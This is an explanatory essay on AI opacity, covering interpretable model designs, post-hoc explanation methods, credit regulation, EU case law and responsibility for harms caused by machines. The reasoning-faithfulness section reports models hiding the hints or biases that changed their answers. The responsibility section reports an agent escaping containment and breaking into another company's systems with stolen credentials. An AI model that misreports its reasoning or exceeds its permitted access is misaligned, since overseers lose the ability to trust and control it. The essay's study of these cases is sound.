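In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each neuron had only a few connections. Then, for each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

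In one task, the model must close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention layer later carries that record to the end of the string.

Another circuit tracks whether one list sits inside another by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Ordinary testing could easily have missed this failure, but it occurred as predicted, both in their model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

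Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for training and for use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial share of the surviving weights one at a time, a far larger share than in an ordinary model with 70 million parameters.

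The company Guide Labs took an approach that requires less computation, making only the model's last step readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters. The researchers first built a system that labelled more than a trillion words and word fragments with some 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, a "concept module" splits its internal state into labelled concepts, learned directions without labels, and a remainder. The score for each possible word is exactly the sum of their contributions. For example, "Paris" might get 2.0 from a concept for France, 1.1 from one for capital cities and 0.4 from everything unlabelled, for a total of 3.5. Switching off the France concept would lower the score to 1.5.

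Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of making the model readable from the effect of training it less. Madsen and colleagues got better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the gap didn't grow with scale. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters and would make up under 1% of a much larger model's. Labelling the training text takes additional resources.

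A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts didn't affect its decisions. The exact sum partly answers this objection, since switching off a concept must change the scores it contributes to. But the label could still be misleading. Training a model to use labelled concepts might cause the strength of "France" to carry information about something else as well, and a user who read only the label wouldn't notice.

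The module also can't show how the model worked out that France was relevant. That happens in the rest of the model, which holds 96% of the parameters and is about as hard to read as any other network. Steerling-8B is far more capable than OpenAI's sparse models, but people can read much less of its reasoning.

Developers might be able to get this kind of partial readability without retraining a leading model, which could take months or years. In *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* (Robinson, 2026), the statistician Bryon Aragam describes adding a small module to a finished model, which translates what the model has learned into a few controls that people can recognise and adjust. Another method, codebook features, represents a network's internal states with a fixed vocabulary, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested it only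 on fairly small models. Even Steerling-8B is about a twentieth the size of GPT-3, so it is an extrapolation to say that the largest models could also be made readable with little sacrifice.

### When a regulator should insist on a simple model

Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The harder case is one in which the simple model does worse. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, worked out what a regulator should do then. (This Nelson is the economist Scott Nelson.)

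They assume that a lender wants the most accurate score it can get, measured by average squared error. The regulator knows what the data look like and has her own ideal score, which may differ from the lender's because she also cares about other things, such as equal treatment. She can't understand a complex model, only a linear summary of it that uses a few variables. She can either restrict the lender to a simple model, which she controls completely, or allow a complex one and dictate what its summary must look like, in which case the lender controls everything the summary leaves out.

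The regulator should allow the complex model if

error in summarising the *disagreement* < error in summarising *her ideal score*

where the disagreement is the lender's ideal score minus hers. Suppose two independent facts about a borrower, a and b, are each +1 for half of people and −1 for the rest. The lender's best score is 3a + 2b + ab. The regulator wants b to count for less, so her ideal is 3a + b + ab. She can follow only one variable at a time.

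| Policy | Score the lender uses | Average squared distance from her ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Require a simple model | 3a | 2 |
| Allow a complex model, check a | 3a + 2b + ab | 1 |
| Allow a complex model, check b | 3a + b + ab | 0 |

She learns most about the lender's score overall by checking a, but the two sides already agree on a. Checking b, where their aims differ, is what Blattner and colleagues call a targeted explanation. If they disagreed about ab instead, and the lender wanted 3a + b + 3ab, neither check would reveal anything. The complex model would be 4 away from her ideal, so she should insist on the simple one.

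Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. Their complex model was a large collection of decision trees, and their simple one was a linear formula with five variables. The regulator wanted smaller differences between majority and minority applicants.

| Lender's model | Squared error | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
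| Complex, unregulated | 0.093 | 4.5 |
| Simple | 0.110 | 1.8 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.103 | 0.9 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.103 | less than 0.1 |

The targeted explanation nearly closed the gap in approvals and reduced accuracy less than the simple model did. Average scores still differed by four percentage points, which could affect the terms people are offered.

These results don't refute Rudin, because they come from a comparison with a five-variable linear formula, and she considers linear models too simple for most such problems. She prefers models that still fit on a page but can, for example, let risk fall with age and then level off. A fairer test would compare the best model of that kind with the decision trees on the same credit files.

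The theory also depends on the regulator knowing in advance where her aims and the lender's diverge, which is a lot to expect. A targeted check for racial disparities won't catch a fault that nobody suspects, but someone reading a short rule list might notice it by chance. Such a check also doesn't help a refused applicant who wants to know how the lender calculated her score.

### Who could have paid for a readable model

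Responsibility for a model's opacity depends on how much would have been lost by avoiding it and on who could have accepted that loss. The easiest case is COMPAS, whose maker could have published the weights at some risk to its licence fees. Rudin and colleagues accept that secrecy can reward companies for research, but they say it isn't needed here, because academics have built equally accurate models and given them away. A county that still pays for COMPAS could use one of those models instead, so it shares the responsibility.

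nH Predict, the tool in the UnitedHealth case, may be similar. Its task, predicting a noisy outcome from a few facts about each patient, is the kind on which Rudin expects a short model to do about as well. That is only a guess until someone compares them, and the company holds the data. Rudin's milder proposal would help, because it would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

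The cost of making a general-purpose language model more understandable depends on how much of the model people want to be able to understand. No single developer could spend 100 times as much as its competitors on a model of the same ability and stay in business. If every developer had to use weight-sparse models, competition would no longer be an excuse, but the public would have much weaker AI. Some people might accept weaker AI for the sake of safety, but one company can't make that choice for everyone.

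If the small penalty that Guide Labs found for a concept module also holds for much larger models, a single developer could accept it and adopt the module alone. A legal requirement would impose the same penalty on every developer. But Guide Labs released Steerling-8B only in February 2026, so it would be unfair to blame a developer for not using the method in 2023. It is fairer to ask how hard the large developers had looked for something like it, since they had far more money to spend on the search.

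Deployers often have the easiest alternatives to opaque models, because they can choose a different tool for each job. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will miss appointments can try a short scoring system before it buys anything opaque. If it wants software to summarise doctors' notes, no one yet fully understands the workings of any model it could buy, so it can avoid opacity only by having people write the summaries.

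## What can be explained when the mechanism is not understood

An organisation that uses a model nobody fully understands can still explain a good deal about its decisions. Suppose Marta, who earns €30,000 a year and owes €12,000, applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's neural network gives her a score of 44, and the bank turns her down because it requires 50. If she asks why and a clerk replies that the model is a black box, she learns only that the bank can't describe the steps between her figures and the score, which may not be what she was asking about.

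The bank may have two of Creel's three kinds of transparency while lacking the third. It lacks functional transparency because it doesn't know what general rule the trained network applies to applicants. It may have structural transparency, since its engineers can know how the code carries out the network's arithmetic. It can have run transparency if it kept a record of what happened when the program processed Marta's application. Suppose the record shows that a clerk typed €12,000 as Marta's debt when she owed €2,000, and the network approves the corrected application. The typing error then explains the refusal, even though nobody has discovered the rule.

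People also want to know different things about a system. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) starts from Humphreys's point that a system is opaque only to a particular person. He then takes four questions from the cognitive scientist David Marr and applies them to a loan assessment system much like Marta's: what the system does, why it does it, how, and where in the system this happens. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while an engineer who has to improve the system needs to know about the quantities between input and output. Marta might ask any of the following.

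| Marta's question | What would answer it | Must the bank know the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| How did the network turn my figures into 44? | A description of its internal steps | Yes |
| Which of my figures counted against me? | Tests that change the figures and record the scores | No, but the answer depends on the test |
| What would have got me the loan? | An altered application that the network approves | No |
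| Why does the bank use this network and this pass mark? | Records of the bank's aims, choices and tests | No |
| Was it right to refuse me? | Evidence about the system and reasons for treating people this way | Philosophers disagree |

### Which inputs mattered

Post-hoc methods are meant to answer Marta's second question without describing the network. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses two leading ones, LIME and SHAP. Both require only sending inputs to the model and reading its outputs.

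To see what they do, suppose the network's scores happen to follow a rule that the bank doesn't know. With money in thousands of euros, the rule is

score = income + 20 − k × (debt above 10)

where k is 3 for people who earn less than 35 and 1 for everyone else. Marta's score is 30 + 20 − 3 × 2, or 44.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application and asks the network to score each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Near Marta's figures, the formula would be

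score ≈ 44 + 1 × (income − 30) − 3 × (debt − 12)

An extra thousand euros of debt lowers her score three times as much as a thousand euros less income does, so the bank might tell her that debt was the main problem.

This formula is a local surrogate, meaning it stands in for the network only near one applicant. For someone who earns €45,000 and owes €12,000, an extra €1,000 of debt lowers the network's score by one point, not the three the formula predicts. The formula also predicts that Marta would need to earn €36,000 to pass, but the network would approve her at €35,000. Babic and colleagues point out that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere. They regard the resulting explanation as a rationalisation of one person's refusal.

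SHAP is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob sharing a $20 taxi. If Alice books it, her part costs $10 and Bob adds $10. If Bob books it, his part costs $15 and Alice adds only $5, because she has the better passenger rating. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob $12.50.

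In a model, the inputs take the place of the passengers. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Marta's values and the others have a comparison applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which those in S, and no others, come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each counts for half.

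Suppose the comparison applicant earns €40,000 and owes €10,000.

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 60 |
| 30 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 | 12 | 58 |
| 30 | 12 | 44 |

Income: ½ × (50 − 60) + ½ × (44 − 58) = −12

Debt: ½ × (58 − 60) + ½ × (44 − 50) = −4

The two values add up to −16, the gap between Marta's score and the other applicant's. They give income three times the weight of debt, whereas LIME's formula gave debt three times the weight of income. Both calculations are correct. LIME describes how small changes would affect Marta's score, while the Shapley values divide up the difference between her score and another applicant's.

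The explanation depends heavily on whom Marta is compared with. If the comparison applicant earned €32,000 and owed €10,000, Marta's income would account for −2 and her debt for −6, so debt would again be the bigger problem. Software usually averages over many comparison applicants, but a person still has to choose them. The software also has to approximate, because the number of groups of inputs doubles with each added input, and 20 inputs give more than a million groups.

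Both methods can also mislead because they test the network on invented applicants. If they vary income and tax separately, they may create an applicant who pays more tax than she earns. A network can behave strangely on such inputs because it wasn't trained on any. A dishonest lender could build a system that penalises applicants from a certain district only when their applications are realistic. An explanation based mostly on impossible applications would then make the system look fair.

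*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how different methods could give a rejected job candidate different explanations. One might attribute the rejection to her education, another might show that changing her gender would reverse the decision, and SHAP might attribute it to a mixture of experience, interview performance and age. An employer could choose the explanation least embarrassing to it. The paper adds that small changes to a model or its data can alter these explanations, and that nobody can guarantee that a post-hoc explanation matches how the model reached its output. This is one reason Rudin wants lenders and courts to use models that people can read.

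### What would have changed the result

The bank can answer Marta's third question more dependably. It can rerun the network with different figures and tell her that the loan would have been approved if she had owed €2,000 less or earned €5,000 more. This is called a counterfactual explanation, and unlike LIME's formula, it needn't be an approximation, because the bank can check each statement by running the network. The bank also doesn't have to reveal the network's weights or data.

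In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that the person who receives a counterfactual can act on it but can't examine the reasons behind it. Whoever selects the counterfactual therefore gains power over her. Pamuk imagines parents whom a child-protection system has rated high-risk. The authorities might tell them that they would keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them.

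Marta's case is milder but has a similar problem. She could borrow €2,000 from her sister without telling the bank, pay off part of her recorded debt and get the loan, though she would be no more able to repay it. The counterfactual describes what would change the network's score, which may differ from what makes someone a safe borrower.

### When a language model writes out its reasons

The bank might instead give applications to a language model that writes several paragraphs of reasoning before it decides. Marta could read those paragraphs, but they might not mention what actually changed the answer. Researchers have tested whether such reasoning does.

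In 2025 Anthropic researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases, though individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. They acknowledged the hint least often, 36% of the time, when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The figure was 79% when the hint was an answer key that someone had supposedly obtained without permission.

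These results don't show rapid improvement since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that his hints were more explicit and his standard for acknowledging them was looser. Judging the same responses by another method raised the overall rate from 70% to 83%. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers, so a customer who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

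Loan decisions are a more realistic test, since nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven language models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications. They made paired versions of each application that differed in one respect, then looked for differences that changed decisions but that the models rarely gave as a reason. They found several, which shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved applications more often when they were written in a formal tone.

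Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues call a systematic shift like this a bias, whether or not it is unfair. They didn't need access to the models' weights, so an outside auditor could use the same method. It can detect only the factors chosen for testing, whether by a person or by another language model.

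A model's written reasoning can also be accurate and yet play little part in producing its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer long before a reader of the text could. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's activations and its text revealed the answer at about the same rate. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the other large model they studied, the gap was smaller on the science questions but didn't disappear. This suggests that the written steps contribute more to the answer on hard problems. When a model already has its answer, it may write out steps only because training taught it to reply that way.

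Even when the reasoning matters, a reader may not be able to tell which parts do. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by having a model finish the same problem 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, then comparing how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence in which the model suspected an error in the set-up made no difference, but a similar sentence about the position of one point raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline did, but much less accurately than was possible given the noise in the measurements.

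The most favourable evidence comes from asking whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each answer. Five other models then predicted what the first would say about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated

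gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of a possible 30 points. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of its answers by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that it has some information about itself that the other models lack. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

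A false account of a mechanism can still give useful predictions. Claude's explanation that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one misdescribed its calculation, but anyone who believed it would have predicted the right sum. Marta should therefore treat a language model's reasoning as evidence about its decision that still needs checking. The bank could check it by changing facts cited in the reasoning, and some that aren't, to see whether the decision changes.

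### Learning about the world from an opaque model

The bank may also hope to learn something general, such as why people fail to repay loans. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that an opaque model can help with such questions. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, she says that the evidence connecting the patterns a model uses to what the model is supposed to be about matters most. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

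Sullivan compares two about equally opaque networks, one that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and one that inferred sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the melanoma network can add to their understanding. The supposed link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, so the other network explains very little, however accurate its predictions are. Sullivan also thinks researchers should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm, for example if people used the supposed link to justify discrimination.

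*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan 2022) discusses a case in which medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions of who would die. But a more readable model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. This was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. As Sullivan says, the fault lay in the connection between the data and the question. But researchers found it by reading the simpler model's rules, then inferred that the network had probably learned the same thing. They can use outside evidence to check whether a pattern is real only after they have some idea of which pattern the model uses.

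Smart and Kasirzadeh describe another explanation that can't come from inside a model. Suppose a hospital's system underestimates how ill patients of a certain race are. An analysis of its inputs might correctly show that past healthcare spending was important, but it wouldn't show that these patients had spent less because they couldn't afford treatment. Someone who knew every weight in the system would still need to know that history to explain the error.

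### Whether justification is enough

Babic and colleagues think that people who demand explanations often ask for the wrong thing. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Marta's debts might be a good reason to refuse her even if the network arrived at 44 by some other route. In their view, post-hoc methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but provide normative ones at most. They would rather have organisations justify their systems openly, by showing that the expected benefits and harms of using them are distributed in an ethically acceptable way. They say people can trust a reliable and justifiable system without understanding it.

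Like Amodei, Babic and colleagues compare AI with medicines, which people trust because of clinical trials and regulators. They add that an American appeals court usually examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. They also argue that understanding doesn't guarantee trust. They imagine a simple, fully transparent system for allocating donor organs that treats patients slightly worse if they drive a red sports car, and say that anyone who understood the system would trust it less.

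The sports car example also supports the other side, because people can object to the rule only once they know about it. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a review of who received organs could easily miss the penalty. The comparison with judges also has a weakness, because a trial judge has to state reasons that another court can examine, and Marta's network doesn't output any. The bank would have to supply them afterwards, and it could find a respectable reason for almost any refusal. Babic and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking for a justification of the system's overall effects, which is harder to invent.

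Whether a justification is good also depends on the decision. Sullivan notes that a doctor can reasonably offer someone extra cancer screening because many people in her postcode fall ill. A judge who refused parole because many people in the prisoner's postcode reoffend would be treating him unfairly, even if the statistics were equally good. Lending is harder to classify, because a bank has to estimate risk from what other borrowers did, but Marta could fairly complain if it gave more weight to her neighbours than to her own record.

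In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) replies to philosophers who say that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. He first argues that accuracy doesn't ensure good results, because people often have the final say. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's answer differed. In another, 181 professional recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

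These studies are good evidence against judging a system by its accuracy alone. They are weaker evidence for explanations, because they don't show that explanations would have helped. Buijsman also accepts that current explanations of AI systems typically fall short.

His procedural case is more persuasive. He brings together arguments that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, plan their lives and see that those with power over them use it legitimately. Proof that a bank's system treats applicants well overall doesn't help Marta if the bank has recorded her debt wrongly. She won't see any reason to dispute the record unless she knows that the debt mattered.

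Buijsman's argument leaves room for organisations to use opaque models, as long as people can explain the final decision without referring to the model. Merely checking the model's outputs is therefore not enough. A loan officer could, for example, decide Marta's case on written criteria and use a network only to flag documents that look inconsistent. Babic and colleagues would allow the network to make the decision if the bank could justify the system. The bank would probably save less money under Buijsman's arrangement, but Marta would get a reason that somebody had actually acted on.

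Pamuk also favours justifying whole systems, but wants the public to be able to judge the justification by standards set through politics. She discusses the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, which used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the policy's first month and a half. Without understanding the software, officials could still explain why they thought the policy was fair and how many wrong revocations they would accept. The public would not learn either of these things even if the department published the phrases that counted most heavily.

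### What the EU's highest court requires

European data protection law, like the AI Act, gives some people a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, and argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more.

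The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data the company used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could use either to challenge a decision. By this standard, Marta's bank couldn't satisfy the law by sending her the network's weights.

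The Court said that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian judges could find it sufficient for the company to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can give this explanation for a network it doesn't understand. But given the words "actually applied", lenders should be cautious about LIME and similar methods, whose formulas are not the ones that produced the decision. A lender that used such a formula would at least need to check any explanation drawn from it against the real model.

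The Court also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that wants to keep information from a customer must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country can't have a general rule that trade secrets override the customer's right to the information, as Austria did. The judgment concerned decisions based solely on automated processing, so it doesn't settle what a lender must tell an applicant when an employee really makes the decision. Where the law does apply, the Court held that a system's user must explain the decision even if the system is complex. If the network alone had decided Marta's case, the clerk who told her it was a black box would still have to explain the decision to her.

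## Whether blame and compensation depend on understanding the model

A bank can explain why it refused someone a loan without knowing how its network reached the score. Opacity is a harder problem when a machine injures someone. If nobody can say why it happened, blaming any person may seem unfair, and the victim may be unable to prove what the law requires for compensation.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

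The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who had worked as a programmer, named this problem in 2004. *The responsibility gap* begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for the things they use. If a man burns down his house with a candle that worked normally, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A user has control over a device because he knows from its instructions, whether printed or simply understood, what it will do.

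Matthias thinks that machines which learn break this arrangement. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do in a particular situation, so they lack that control.
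3. Nobody else has more control over the machine than they do.
4. Therefore, when such a machine causes certain harms, it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In one of his examples, a lift system learns to reduce waiting times in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting worth a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but not what the lift will do at a given moment. The system also learns by trial and error, so some mistakes are part of how it works. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping uses less battery power, and it runs into a child.

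Matthias called neural networks black boxes because people could only test them with patterns and could not look up what a network had stored or, more importantly, what it had failed to store. He thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

### How much foresight responsibility requires

Responsibility plausibly requires knowledge, but less than Matthias demands. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend doesn't know that another car is coming, but we still blame her for the crash because she knew that crashes happen this way. Similarly, a lift manufacturer may know that its system will occasionally strand someone without knowing whom or when.

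Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing within 1% of the optimum, is no use for deciding responsibility because it doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make errors. But people rarely have guarantees about anything they are responsible for. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die. The maker of a fair die chooses the probabilities but not how any roll lands. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row would injure the player. If a million people each rolled the die five times, about 770 would get hurt. The maker could foresee that number quite accurately and print a warning or sell a different die.

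Unlike the die maker, a model's developer can't calculate the probabilities from the design. It has to estimate them by testing and will miss some rare failures. Hilbert's comparison therefore works for kinds of harm that tests or earlier incidents have revealed, but less well for harm nobody had thought of.

The claim that learning removes control is also too strong. The lift manufacturer could add an ordinary rule that overrides the learned part of the program and sends a car to anyone who has waited five minutes. The robot's maker could limit its speed. Neither company needs to know what its machine has learned. These limits work because a sensor can measure waiting time and speed, but nobody can write such a simple rule against giving bad medical advice.

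Matthias's examples also involve machines that keep learning after purchase. A developer that fixes a model's weights before release can at least test the version people will use. Researchers can also now read some, though not all, of what a network has stored.

### The choice to use an unpredictable machine

Critics of Matthias often reply that someone who chooses to use a system she knows she can't predict is responsible for that choice. The owner of a tiger can't say that its attack was unforeseeable. Kroll makes a similar argument about organisations that deploy software.

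The reply fits the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face well. According to Hilbert, the operator had turned off safety classifiers to measure how good an AI agent was at cybersecurity tasks. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions, spread over four and a half days. The operator could have foreseen this kind of harm, even though nobody had predicted an attack on that company, because it was testing hacking ability without the usual safeguards.

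Matthias anticipated the reply in another footnote. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* an unpredictable lift without properly warning buyers, but he called this a different point and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. He is right that it is a different point. Someone can be responsible for a good choice that led to harm.

His example of a cancer test shows where the reply fails. The software checks biopsies for lung cancer in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Suppose it finds 95 cancers that would otherwise have killed the patients, and wrongly diagnoses 50 healthy people. Those 50 people suffer real harm, but if the clinic warned them about false alarms and arranged further tests, it is hard to see what anyone did wrong. Being able to explain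 why it used the software doesn't make the clinic blameworthy for the false alarms.

The reply also fails for dangers that nobody had reason to suspect. Developers know in general that an opaque model may surprise them, but people know this about most new technologies. Blaming a developer for a particular harm requires showing that it ignored a more specific warning or skipped a test that a careful developer would have run.

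The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks someone is still responsible in these cases, but in a weaker sense. His *AI and Responsibility* discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he tell them what happened and what precautions he took, even if he did his best. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person has it if she caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. Her answer doesn't need to be technical, so a developer could give one without knowing how its model works internally.

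This is a plausible account of what a decent developer owes the people its product has hurt, but Matthias could accept it and still say that nobody is to blame. A better reply may be to question whether that is always a problem. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. It would be unjust for the technician's employer to make someone else pay for the vehicle. Likewise, when a machine harms someone even though everyone took proper care, the injustice may lie in leaving the victim uncompensated rather than in the lack of a culprit.

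In 2023 Matthias put more weight on the power of companies and the wealthy than on whether people can predict a machine's behaviour. The Irish Times (2023) reports him as saying that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

### Many hands

A victim may also struggle to find the responsible person because many people contributed to the harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) recounts that she listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

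Kiener gives an example in which two people contribute to an accident. Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly when wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the accident.

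Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each fully answerable, not half responsible, because one person's involvement doesn't excuse the other's. He therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias describes. If testers, interface designers and safety consultants are also involved, more people owe the victim an answer, though some may have stronger obligations than others.

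In practice, having many responsible parties could leave a victim no better off. Carol can point to the tyres and Dan to the software, and a lawyer has to decide whom to sue. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* warns that when it is unclear who is accountable, people will regard harms as accidents and victims will bear the cost of "bad luck".

This problem is different from opacity, since Carol and Dan could disagree even if both understood every line of the software. Opacity makes the problem worse. Investigators can examine a car's tyres separately from its sensors, but Singhal points out that a trained model's many contributors are "folded into a single artifact". The people who chose the text, ranked the answers and wrote the guidelines all influenced the same weights, so nobody can isolate each person's contribution.

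### Who is to blame and who must pay

*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates the question of who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from the question of who has to compensate the victim. Matthias mostly treated the two together. The paper argues that they require different information to answer and that neither answer implies the other.

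Kiener mentions a case that helps show what the information might be. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny. Suppose she had done it and burned her hand.

| What one needs to know about | To decide who is to blame | To decide who must compensate her |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether reasonable testing would have revealed that it might give such advice | Whether it gave the advice and, under some laws, whether it was defective |
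| The developer's conduct | What the company knew, which warnings it had received and what safeguards it rejected | Often nothing, if the law doesn't require fault |
| The harm | Whether it was of a kind the company should have expected | How bad the burn was and whether the advice led to it |

None of this requires a step-by-step account of how Alexa arrived at the words, though such an account could help. If the company's researchers had found the part of the system that produced dangerous dares and managers had decided to leave it unchanged, that would be strong evidence for blame.

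A company can deserve blame without owing anyone money, for example if it releases a chatbot it knows gives deadly advice and, by luck, nobody follows the advice. People can also receive compensation when nobody is to blame. The United States taxes every dose of certain vaccines to compensate people the vaccines may have injured. Hilbert reports that about 60% of the awards come from settlements in which the government has not found that the vaccine caused the injury.

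A similar fund for AI could pay victims without anyone having to understand a model. But it would do little to explain what went wrong, and it might reduce the pressure on developers to prevent further injuries unless riskier companies had to pay more into it.

### What is hard to prove about an opaque model

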